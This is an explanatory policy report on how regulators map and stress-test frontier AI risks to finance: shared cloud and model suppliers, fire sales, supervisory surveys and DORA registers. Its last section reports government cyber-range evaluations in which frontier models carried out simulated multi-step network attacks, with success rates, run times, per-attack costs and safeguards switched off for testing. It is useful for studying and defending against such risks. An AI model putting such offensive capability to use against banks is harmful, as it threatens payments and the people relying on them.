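# Mapping and stress-testing the risks that frontier AI poses to the financial system

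## Who maps AI risks to finance, and the channels they list

A financial system moves payments, supplies credit, and lets people and firms save, insure and trade. Financial stability means that it keeps doing these things when something goes wrong. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, says in *FIFAI II*, its account of an October 2025 workshop, that a stable system absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. Since spring 2026, central banks and finance ministries have treated frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) as something that could start or worsen a financial crisis.

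Officials map a risk by tracing the route a shock would take, for example from a cloud company to a bank and then to the firms that expected payments from the bank. They test it by assuming a severe but plausible shock and working out who would lose what. They are looking for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the financial system that can turn a shock into a crisis. Security engineers use the same word for a weakness in computer code, which is better called a software flaw when discussing both subjects. The underlying concern is systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide payments, credit or other essential services.

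### How a solvent firm runs out of cash

A firm is solvent when it owns more than it owes. A solvent firm can still be unable to pay today's bills. Banks are especially exposed to this because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years.

A hypothetical bank has $10 billion in cash, $20 billion in government bonds and $70 billion in loans, funded by $90 billion from depositors and $10 billion from shareholders. A rumour spreads and depositors withdraw $40 billion. Cash and bonds cover $30 billion. The bank has to sell loans to raise the other $10 billion, and a buyer with one afternoon to look at them offers 70 cents on the dollar. The bank therefore sells loans with a face value of about $14.3 billion, and shareholders' equity falls from $10 billion to $5.7 billion. The bank is still solvent on paper, with $55.7 billion of loans against $50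 billion of deposits. But if the remaining depositors leave too, those loans will fetch only $39 billion at the same price and the bank will fail. This could happen even if every borrower would have repaid in full, given time.

Funding liquidity is a firm's ability to get cash when its payments are due. Market liquidity is the ability to sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. The bank ran short of funding liquidity, and the lack of market liquidity turned the shortage into a loss. A central bank can stop this sequence by lending cash against the loans, provided the bank can show what it owns and the payment systems are running. A cyber attack might prevent either. It can also cause a bank with plenty of cash to miss its payments because its software is down.

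Real runs rarely stem from a shortage of cash alone. When Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in one day in March 2023, the bonds it held had fallen in value, so depositors also had reason to doubt its solvency. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) uses the $42 billion figure as a benchmark for faster runs in the future.

A fund with no depositors can get into the same trouble. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its investors' money, borrows $80 million, and holds $100 million of shares. Its lender allows it to hold shares worth at most five times its investors' money. If prices fall 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the investors' money is down to $15 million. The fund can now hold only $75 million of shares, so it has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of what it holds. If other funds hold the same shares on the same terms, their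 selling lowers the price again and forces them all to sell more, which is called a fire sale.

Fire sales are one form of contagion, the spread of distress from one firm, market or country to others. Distress can also spread when a bank does not receive a payment and so may be unable to make its own, or when customers run from a healthy bank because it resembles a failed one. Two banks that owe each other nothing can also go down at the same time because they rent computers from the same company, which matters a good deal for AI.

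A stress test of the invented bank would measure how large a withdrawal it could meet, and for how many days. Testing firms one at a time misses the fire sale, since each fund might pass if it were the only seller. Fire sales happen partly because no firm counts the effect of its own sales on the others. A system-wide stress test puts banks, funds, insurers and clearing houses (the firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the trade) through the same shock and lets them respond to one another. The Bank of England has run one, the system-wide exploratory scenario, and its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) cited it in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) as a study of this kind of selling.

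### Who does the work

National authorities hold most of the power. A central bank can lend cash in a crisis and usually oversees the payment systems. A finance ministry writes the laws and controls the public money that a rescue would need. In Britain, the FPC, which is part of the Bank of England, looks at the whole system, on the reasoning that well-run firms can still do collective damage. For the 2025 workshop, Canada brought together its finance ministry, central bank and supervisor, the Global Risk Institute (a research body), and more than 50 experts. In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the whole system, and its Advisory Scientific Committee supplies the academic analysis.

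The international bodies mostly coordinate. The G7 brings together finance ministers and central bank governors from seven rich democracies, and the G20 does the same for a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB's members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and six regional groups connect it with about 70 more (FSB, 2026). Its secretariat is in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for joint research. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines the financial sectors of its member countries and advises those that lack the staff to do it themselves.

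None of these international bodies can give orders to a commercial bank, let alone to an AI company. The FSB's decisions have no legal force. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which advises the seven countries' finance ministers and central bank governors on cyber security in finance, said that its statement on AI was meant to raise awareness and sets no rules or guidance (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). But these bodies can publish a shared list of dangers and ask their members to act on it, which is why the lists matter.

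### From a list in 2024 to a letter in 2026

The FSB drew up the list that most others start from in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It named four vulnerabilities:

- dependence on outside suppliers, and the small number of those suppliers;
- market correlations, meaning that firms with similar models and data may trade, lend and price alike;
- cyber attack;
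- model risk, data quality and governance, which covers models that give wrong answers their owners cannot explain or catch.

The FSB thought existing rules already dealt with many of these problems, and its first recommendation was to collect better data. It returned to this subject a year later in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025).

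On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public and which it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a day, according to Rodríguez Fernández, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of the largest American banks. Most policymakers had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings the following week, but many ended up talking about Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

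Most of the officials in the room could not check Anthropic's claims about the model, which it had shared with about 40 companies. Some European regulators and executives complained that they had not been kept informed, and most of them had not been able to test the model, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. One bank executive said the matter was serious if true, but that it was too early to know. The alarm in April rested largely on what Anthropic had said. By June, the UK government's AI Security Institute had published its own trials, which pointed in the same direction.

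The G7 finance ministers and governors met in Paris on 18 May and issued a communiqué dated the next day. In paragraph 21, the G7 (2026) wrote that the Cyber Expert Group is making "additional efforts to map cybersecurity risks and opportunities related to artificial intelligence" because of recent developments in frontier AI. This commitment covers only cyber security and has no deadline. Paragraph 24 deals with AI in finance more generally, and the tasks it lists are discussion among experts and surveys of how businesses are adopting the technology. System-wide stress tests appear in paragraph 20, which covers funds and other non-bank lenders and does not mention AI, and the G7 did not link these tests to the mapping work.

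Bailey's letter to the G20 finance ministers and governors, which the FSB published on 31 August 2026, comes closer to joining them. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside organisations in a series of incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, and the European Central Bank had given banks until 31 October to produce plans for dealing with the new models. Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing on them. He also asked governments to prioritise the safe release of new models, since many countries have no procedure for it, and argued that a country with weak defences or slow recovery could make others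 vulnerable.

The second half of the letter received less attention. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) summarises Bailey's worry about investors who buy shares with borrowed money, at high prices, in a market that a few companies dominate. AI companies and the large cloud companies also own stakes in one another, so a loss at one could spread to the others and across borders.

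### Four official lists side by side

Four lists cover the period. The first is the FSB's, and the second is the FPC's from April 2025, in the Bank of England paper already mentioned. The ESRB's scientific committee published a third in 2025. Rodríguez Fernández reports that the committee examined eleven features of AI and judged that five could significantly amplify systemic risk. The fourth and least formal list is in an IMF blog post, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026).

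| Danger | FSB, 2024 | Bank of England (FPC), 2025 | ESRB committee, 2025 | IMF (Adrian), 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a shared supplier | Yes | Yes | Concentration and entry barriers | Yes |
| Models that act alike | Yes, as market correlations | Yes, in financial markets | Model uniformity; speed | Yes, in trading and lending |
| Errors in firms' own models | Yes | Yes, in banks' and insurers' core decisions | Overreliance and excessive trust; monitoring challenges | Partly, as opacity |
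| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | No separate entry | Yes |
| Fraud, manipulation, collusion | Outside the four | Inside the market and cyber entries | No separate entry | Fraud only, under cyber |
| Supervisors' own use of AI | Outside the four | No separate entry | No separate entry | Yes |
| Fall in AI-related assets | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |

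All four lists include shared suppliers and models that act alike. The bodies agree fairly well on these risks, but their findings aren't independent because they share members and cite one another. The ESRB committee listed five features of the technology, so it left out cyber attacks, which are something people do with it.

Each list covers a different kind of item. The FSB listed vulnerabilities, while the FPC listed places where banks and markets use AI and added an outside threat. Adrian's headings are closer to a work plan for supervisors. As a result, a shock (an attack), a vulnerability (too few suppliers) and an amplifier (speed) can appear side by side as if they were alternatives, although a serious incident would probably involve all three.

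The bottom row is the most surprising, because none of the four treats the price of AI companies as an AI risk. The FPC did say that its list was incomplete and that AI could ruin some borrowers' businesses, leaving their lenders with losses. Some participants in the Canadian workshop thought job losses and the resulting bad loans would be the main source of an AI-related crisis. Even in August 2026, Bailey raised a fall in AI shares and debt as part of general market conditions, separately from his warning about frontier models. That separation is hard to defend in a map of AI risks, since one piece of news about an AI company could set off both kinds of risk.

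Cyber attack had become the top concern by the end of August 2026, but earlier sources focused on how AI could affect markets. The FPC reported that herding and market concentration came first when the IMF asked people in capital markets what they feared from generative AI. At the Canadian workshop, 44% of participants chose autonomous AI that influences markets as a significant contributor to systemic risk. That was more than chose any other answer, though cyber attack was not an option because it had its own workshop. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament in mid-April 2026 that it was running scenarios and simulations on AI. Mythos was already in the news, but the testing the Bank described was still about herding and AI agents in trading. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions,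 such as trades or payments, with little human input.

No bank failed in between, but officials revised their estimate of what attackers could do. The change seems reasonable. In 2024 the FSB had already cited research in which language models carried out successful attacks on their own, and it had warned that criminals might benefit before defenders did. Most central bank cyber experts in a survey the FSB quoted at the time, however, expected generative AI to bring more security benefits than risks. The phrase "most immediate" also describes only timing. Easier hacking does not make herding less likely, and a market fall could still cost more than an attack.

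### Turning a list into a map

The FPC's paper has the beginnings of a method. A shock hits a firm with some weakness, features of the system enlarge the damage, and it reaches the economy through an important institution, an important market or a vital service. Rodríguez Fernández uses a more elaborate method, a grid that crosses three layers (firm, sector, infrastructure) with the FPC's four channels. This gives 12 boxes, or 60 combinations when the ESRB committee's five features are added as modifiers. The grid helps check that nothing has been left out, but it doesn't give an order of events, which a test needs.

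A row puts the events in order and needs six entries: the shock, the first firm hit, the transmission channel (the route by which a shock in one place causes losses or disruption in another), the amplifier, the service lost, and the data that could show whether any of this is plausible. The row below covers an invented attack on a cloud company that hosts payment software for several banks.

| Entry | Example | What supports it |
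|---|---|---|
| Shock | Attackers use a frontier model to find an unknown software flaw in the payment software and exploit it | Official warnings, developers' claims and early trials |
| First firm hit | The cloud company, then a mid-sized bank that depends on it | Contracts and supplier registers, where supervisors have them |
| Transmission channel | The bank cannot send payments due that day, and the receivers run short of cash | Payment records; this step is ordinary banking |
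| Amplifier | Other banks use the same supplier, and companies' automated treasury tools move deposits away at the first news | Market shares for the supplier; hardly anything for the treasury tools |
| Service lost | Time-critical payments such as wages and house purchases | Firms' own lists of important services |
| Available data | Surveys of AI use, supervisors' conversations with firms, market-share figures | Weak on suppliers' suppliers and on AI-related incidents |

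The right-hand column shows that the payment step is well understood, the attack step depends on an estimate that keeps changing, and the account of the treasury tools is close to guesswork, although both the FSB and the Canadian workshop raised those tools as a threat to bank deposits. When an official report puts the whole story in one sentence, every step sounds equally certain. A central bank with a limited budget would learn more from studying the treasury tools than from describing the payment step again.

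A past attack offers a useful check on the template. According to Rodríguez Fernández, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023 and disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion in assets backed by US Treasuries. The attack fits the template's first three entries, with a shock, a first firm and a lost service, but the trouble went little further. The FPC judged that recent ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers had not affected financial stability. One reading is that the amplifier, the fourth entry, was missing. If that is right, a row with a severe shock but no amplifier describes harm to one firm, and a map full of such rows would exaggerate systemic risk.

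A row can also mislead by starting too late. If the first firm hit is a technology company that no financial supervisor oversees, a row that begins one step later, at the bank, omits the shared cause. The data entry can mislead too, because information about AI use is patchy. The FSB described authorities' knowledge as irregular snapshots of narrow groups of institutions, with an even poorer view of lightly regulated firms. About half the respondents to the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they were using. An empty box may therefore mean either that there is no link or that nobody has asked about one. Adrian wants supervisors to map dependence on AI suppliers across the whole system, as well as correlations between trading strategies. This would fill some of these gaps, but it would require information that firms do not now have to hand over.

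The official entries fall into four transmission channels. The first is operational disruption, in which an attack, a faulty update or a supplier's outage stops systems and the payments or trades that depend on them. The second is automated decisions that move together, where many firms' models or agents sell, withdraw or refuse credit at the same moment. Model error belongs in this channel only when firms share the error, because a bad model at a single bank is a problem for that bank's supervisor. The third is exploitation for gain, which covers fraud, false news, market manipulation and collusion, including collusion between trading systems that their owners never intended. The fourth is a fall in the value of AI-related assets, which would cause losses at banks and funds that hold the shares and debt of AI companies or lend against them.

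Dependence on a few suppliers is not listed as a separate channel because it can worsen all four. The channels can also overlap. A serious attack through a well-known model would stop payments and, on the same day, give investors a reason to sell their holdings in the company that made it. Bailey allows for this in his letter, where he warns that one large shock, or several together, could trigger multiple vulnerabilities at once.

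## Finding the suppliers that many financial firms share

A bank may rent computers from one company, buy payment software from another and send its customers' questions to a third company's AI model. Supervisors have long checked how each bank manages its own contracts. To map systemic risk, they also need to know how many banks depend on the same companies.

### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose twenty banks each have a 1% chance of a severe outage in any year, and the outages are independent, so an outage at one bank doesn't make an outage at another more likely. The chance that five particular banks all fail is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. There are 15,504 ways to pick five banks out of twenty, and the chance that the other fifteen all stay up is about 0.86. Multiplying these three numbers gives a 1.33 in a million chance that exactly five banks fail. Including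 the cases where six or more fail, the chance of five or more failures is about 1.4 in a million.

Suppose instead that ten of the banks rely on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and takes all ten down when it does. The chance of ten banks failing together is then about 1% a year, some 7,000 times the earlier figure for five or more. Even this ratio understates the difference, because five independent outages in one year would probably fall on different days, while the ten would start within the same hour.

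A supervisor could not see the difference in the banks' individual records, because each bank still has a 1% chance of an outage and the expected number of bank outages is 0.2 a year in both cases. The system with the shared supplier has a 33% chance of going ten years without an outage, against 13% for the independent banks, so a supervisor who judged by the past decade might well prefer it. The European Central Bank (ECB) said in November 2026 that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in the euro area banking system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). That record is weak evidence about the risk from shared suppliers, because a system that depends on one can also go years without an outage.

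The 1% figure is made up, and real failure rates are hard to estimate because severe failures are rare. Finding out which banks share a supplier is easier, though no authority has a complete answer.

### Asking the firms

The most direct method is to survey firms. The Bank of England runs a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the survey takes place every two years. The Bank published the fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded but only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed results come from those 105. The firms that took part may not resemble the rest of the sector.

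The table compares the results with those of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 2026 supplier shares come from a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI that outside suppliers provide | About a third of use cases | 39% of systems |
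| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |
| Large general-purpose or generative models | 17% of use cases | 56% of systems |

Every measure rose between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, which supports the claim that firms depend more on the largest suppliers than they did. The figures are poor evidence of how fast that dependence grew, because the respondents and some of the questions changed, and the 2024 survey counted use cases while the 2026 survey counted systems.

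Each supplier's share is its share of the relationships that firms reported, so a small broker's contract with a cloud company counts as much as a big bank's. But AI use is very uneven. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. A supplier with only a few customers could therefore support a large part of the financial system if those customers were among the ten.

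AI agents are common, but few can act alone. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed them, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin. If a model provider went down tomorrow, most of these firms would probably have slower staff and longer queues, whereas a cloud failure could stop payments.

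The survey also found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems. For these systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500. The information a firm can give the Bank about a supplier's resilience therefore often comes from the supplier rather than from the firm's own checks.

In the two years between one edition of the survey and the next, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and governments changed their plans in response. Suppliers also change their products between surveys, so a firm can name its model provider correctly and be running a different model a month later. The Bank and the FCA consult industry and outside experts through a group called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), for February, record members saying that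 firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice, and that this is a possible source of correlated risk.

A list of the tasks firms use AI for can also hide a shared supplier. One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection look unrelated, but the ECB found that the same technology could expose both to a common risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

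### Reading the contracts

A register improves on a survey because firms have to fill it in and it names the supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology. Firms record who supplies each service and which of their functions depend on it, and supervisors collect the registers once a year. An authority can then match the names across firms to see which suppliers many of them use.

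Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen (FI), has published counts of the technology suppliers that Swedish financial firms use. There are thousands, and most serve only a few of the firms. About one in ten has at least 50 contracts across more than 20 financial firms, according to Realtid's *FI: Externa leverantörer bakom nästan hälften av it-incidenterna*. That is still hundreds of companies, too many to examine closely. FI narrowed its search to outsourced services where an interruption could do serious harm, the contracts are complex, the supplier is hard to replace and the firm's oversight is inadequate. It plans to concentrate its supervision on these services.

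The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) raises two objections to relying on the DORA registers. Some financial institutions are exempt from keeping a register, so the combined registers do not cover the whole system. The registers also may not fully capture dependencies further down the supply chain, including underlying technology and open-source components (software that anyone may use and change for free).

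The gap in coverage is tolerable if the missing firms are small and use a variety of suppliers. It is more worrying if they all buy the same cheap package, which seems quite possible for small firms. The supply-chain objection is more serious because a register is meant to identify the suppliers that many firms share. One bank might buy fraud detection from a software company while another buys a customer chatbot from a different one, and both products could use the same AI model, running in the same data centre. The register would list two suppliers with one customer each, and might omit the company that could stop both products from working.

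Open-source software is harder still to find in a list of contracts, because a bank can download it without signing one. The ESRB points out that a flaw in a widely used library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products) could compromise large parts of the financial system. To find such libraries, an authority would need inventories of the components in each product, which only the software's makers can supply reliably. The consortium has begun work with the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British industry body, to make the AI supply chain more transparent. According to the February minutes, that chain includes hardware and data as well as cloud services.

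### Naming critical suppliers and comparing countries

A register helps an authority find a supplier but gives it no power over that supplier. To give regulators that power, governments designate certain companies as critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt many financial firms. Financial regulators can then examine a designated technology company directly, instead of relying on its contracts with the firms it supplies.

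In the EU, the designation draws on the DORA registers. The three European supervisory authorities published their first list of 19 companies in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In Britain, the finance ministry decides which companies to designate. Insurance Journal reported that the Treasury Committee criticised the ministry in April 2026 for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year.

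A shock can also start at a supplier that is not on such a list. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, notes that the Bank expects important technology providers to be resilient whether or not they have critical status. It also raises a case that readers of a list of dangerous suppliers might not think of, in which a company that suspects an attack switches off a shared service as a precaution and disrupts its customers, even if the suspicion proves wrong.

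Designation could also lead cautious banks to treat the official list as a list of approved suppliers and move their business to the suppliers on it. Adrian warns against policies that implicitly favour a few approved AI providers, because such policies would increase the dependence that supervisors are trying to limit. He recommends setting minimum resilience standards for key providers and planning for outages that hit many firms at once.

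The FSB's 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption addresses a different problem: national authorities ask different questions, and their answers are hard to combine. It offers them indicators for each vulnerability on the FSB's 2024 list, with generative AI suppliers as a case study. For a supplier, the useful indicators are how many firms use the service, how critical it is to them and how easily they could replace it. The FSB does not run a regular count of its own, so the indicators are only as current as the national data behind them. When the FSB looked, most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. They lacked common definitions and struggled to judge how critical an AI service was, which is a serious handicap, as the next example suggests.

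### Why market share misleads

In an invented example, two suppliers serve a group of twenty banks. Eight of the banks rent computers from a cloud company, and each can move to a standby supplier in two hours. Two banks use a specialised payment program that would take nine months to replace. If each supplier fails for 72 hours, its customers lose service for the length of the outage or the time they need to switch, whichever is shorter. The cloud failure therefore causes 16 bank-hours of lost service (eight banks for two hours each). The payment failure causes 144 (two banks for 72 hours each), nine times as many, although the payment supplier has only a quarter as many customers.

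That calculation assumes the standby supplier has room for all eight cloud customers. If it can take only three, the other five wait out the full 72 hours and the total rises from 16 bank-hours to 366. Each bank's plan was sound, but most of the plans failed because the banks needed to use them on the same day. The consortium's members similarly worried in February that when a few companies provide most of the computing capacity, firms may have little to fall back on if a widely used AI service breaks down.

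How long a disruption is acceptable also depends on the service. A bank could probably manage without its chatbot for 72 hours, but it could not delay payments for house purchases that long. Supervisors use the term "impact tolerance" for the longest or largest disruption of a service that a firm or authority judges acceptable. A useful supplier map would therefore record, for each service, the number of firms affected, the time they need to switch and the impact tolerance. If firms need longer to switch than the tolerance allows, the supplier deserves attention even if its market share is tiny.

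Most switching times are untested claims. According to Lewis Silkin, firms in the 2026 survey described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. A programmer can quickly redirect requests to a rival model, which makes models look easier to replace than cloud services. But the rival may answer differently, and a bank that uses a model in lending would have to test the new one before trusting it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that a workshop found limited alternatives for both models and computing power. This finding is more informed opinion than measurement, because the workshop drew on a survey of its leaders' own professional network.

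### How shared suppliers have failed

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. The company withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and some firms took days to recover. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

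CrowdStrike would have been near the bottom of a ranking of suppliers by their share of Windows computers. It was important because large organisations with essential services were the most likely to pay for its protection. The 80 minutes also understate the disruption, which lasted until customers had finished their own repairs. The cause was a routine update to a security product. The ESRB expects more accidental outages of this type as firms rush to fix software flaws before attackers can use them.

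The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption". It says frontier AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. A worldwide outage that autumn shut users out of Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams messaging. Microsoft blamed a network problem and ruled out a cyber attack, according to Playtech's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri*. Losing email does not stop a bank's payment system, but it takes away the tools that staff at several banks, and their supervisors, would use to deal with a payment failure. A supplier can therefore matter for recovery even when no vital service runs on it.

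Incident reports show how often suppliers are involved, though the figures vary a lot. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports, citing the ECB, that about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. In Sweden, FI linked 48.7% of serious IT incidents between April 2025 and mid-October 2026 to a supplier. Both figures draw on reports under DORA, but the ECB counted only incidents that began at a supplier, and only at banks, while FI counted incidents with any link to a supplier, at financial firms of all kinds. These differences in definition could easily explain most of the gap.

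Neither number measures systemic risk. Most major incidents at euro area banks had a small impact, and the most common root cause in Sweden was a fault in the firm's own systems, which usually stops only one firm. In the example of the twenty banks, a supplier failure that stopped half the banks at once would count as a single event in the supplier's records and could easily be missing from a decade of data. Attacks made up only a small share of FI's incidents, but FI cautions that an intruder can spend a long time studying a system and establishing a foothold in it before anything appears in the reports.

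### Whether one large supplier is safer than many small ones

A large cloud company can afford security teams that no mid-sized bank could match. The ECB adds that large providers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at finding software flaws, and the expertise to use them. They can fix their systems before attackers get the same models. A bank that leaves such a supplier for a small local one to diversify may become easier to break into.

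But the ECB also points out that heavy reliance on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. Even a supplier that is usually excellent can bring down a large part of the banking system if it fails badly. The ECB adds that most of these suppliers have their headquarters outside the EU, where another government could restrict what they sell.

Suppose the shared supplier in the twenty-bank example has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, a tenth of the chance for a bank on its own. The expected number of bank outages falls from 0.2 to 0.11 a year, so the banks and their customers are better off in an ordinary year. But the chance that ten banks fail together is 0.1%, about 700 times the chance that five or more would fail if all twenty were independent. A bank choosing for itself would take the safer supplier, but a central bank might prefer that some banks chose differently because it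 has to worry about ten failing at once.

But the comparison assumes that the twenty banks are independent, and real banks probably are not. The ESRB notes that financial institutions often use the same or very similar technology. If banks that run their own computers all use one operating system, and a flaw in it has a 0.1% yearly chance of stopping all of them, then spreading them across small suppliers would make ordinary outages more frequent without reducing the risk of a mass failure.

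Frontier AI probably weakens the case for many small suppliers, because it makes flaws in common software easier to find and small suppliers are slower to fix them. It also makes a successful attack on a large supplier more valuable, since one flaw would give access to many customers. Which effect is larger depends on how much software the small suppliers have in common, which is where the existing registers are weakest. Until authorities know more about suppliers further down the chain, pushing banks away from large suppliers in general would be rash. It is easier to justify asking banks to test moving their most time-critical services to another supplier, with several banks running the test at once.

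## Estimating how frontier AI changes the cyber shock

A map of suppliers shows which banks could lose service together, but to run a stress test, an authority also has to describe the attack. The financial damage depends largely on four inputs: how many firms lose service at once, how long the disruption lasts, whether data are merely unavailable or also wrong, and how much warning the firms get. Nobody can measure these inputs directly, so the authority has to estimate them from data on how often AI models complete hacking tests, how quickly and at what cost they do so, and how many software flaws people find and fix. Several steps in that estimate are guesswork.

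### What the spring 2026 tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two kinds of test. One is a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the testers plant a flaw that the model has to find and use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The BIS bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later. However, Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives Mythos a higher score. The two published scores for Mythos are 4.4 percentage points apart, while GPT-5.5 beat the lower one by only 2.8, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

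The other test, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps to take control of the whole network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 got through 34% of it on average, according to the ESRB. In April 2026 Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of Mythos finished it in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The newer Mythos also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system, where the April version had failed. AISI had warned against reading much into the earlier failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

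The 32-step test is the more useful one for a financial scenario because it measures whether a model can carry an attack through. If a model can only find flaws, the attacker needs a skilled person for each target, and skilled people are scarce. With a model that can do the whole sequence, the attacker can run many copies and attack many banks in the same night. But the test network was small and weakly defended, and the test assumed that the intruder had already got in. According to UK Finance (2026), the FPC judged in July that the tests did not yet show models reliably breaking into well-defended targets.

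Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, based on the use of about 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The same attack would cost about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

These are prices per attempt. If Mythos succeeds three times in ten, each success costs between about $17,000 and $33,000. At the midpoint, an attacker with $1 million could pay for about 40 successes if the targets were as weakly defended as the test network. The $50 figure is harder to use because it comes without a success rate, and a cheap model might never finish the attack.

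### What later models changed

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the target. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

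*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both costs are far below the BIS estimate for Mythos, although the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, not much less than the 100 million the BIS assumed. Differences in token pricing may explain some of the gap. Still, at a few hundred dollars a run, money would hardly limit how many banks an attacker could try.

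For a bank, the most important limit of the test is that no security staff were watching the network for intruders, although its computers had automated protection. A 15-hour attack on a real bank would give the security team 15 hours to notice it. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended. Help Net Security adds that the network had no cloud services or real users, which makes it unlike most companies' networks.

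Other features of the test may have understated the danger. A bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the NCSC also cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The FPC's July judgement therefore still stands in December, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker.

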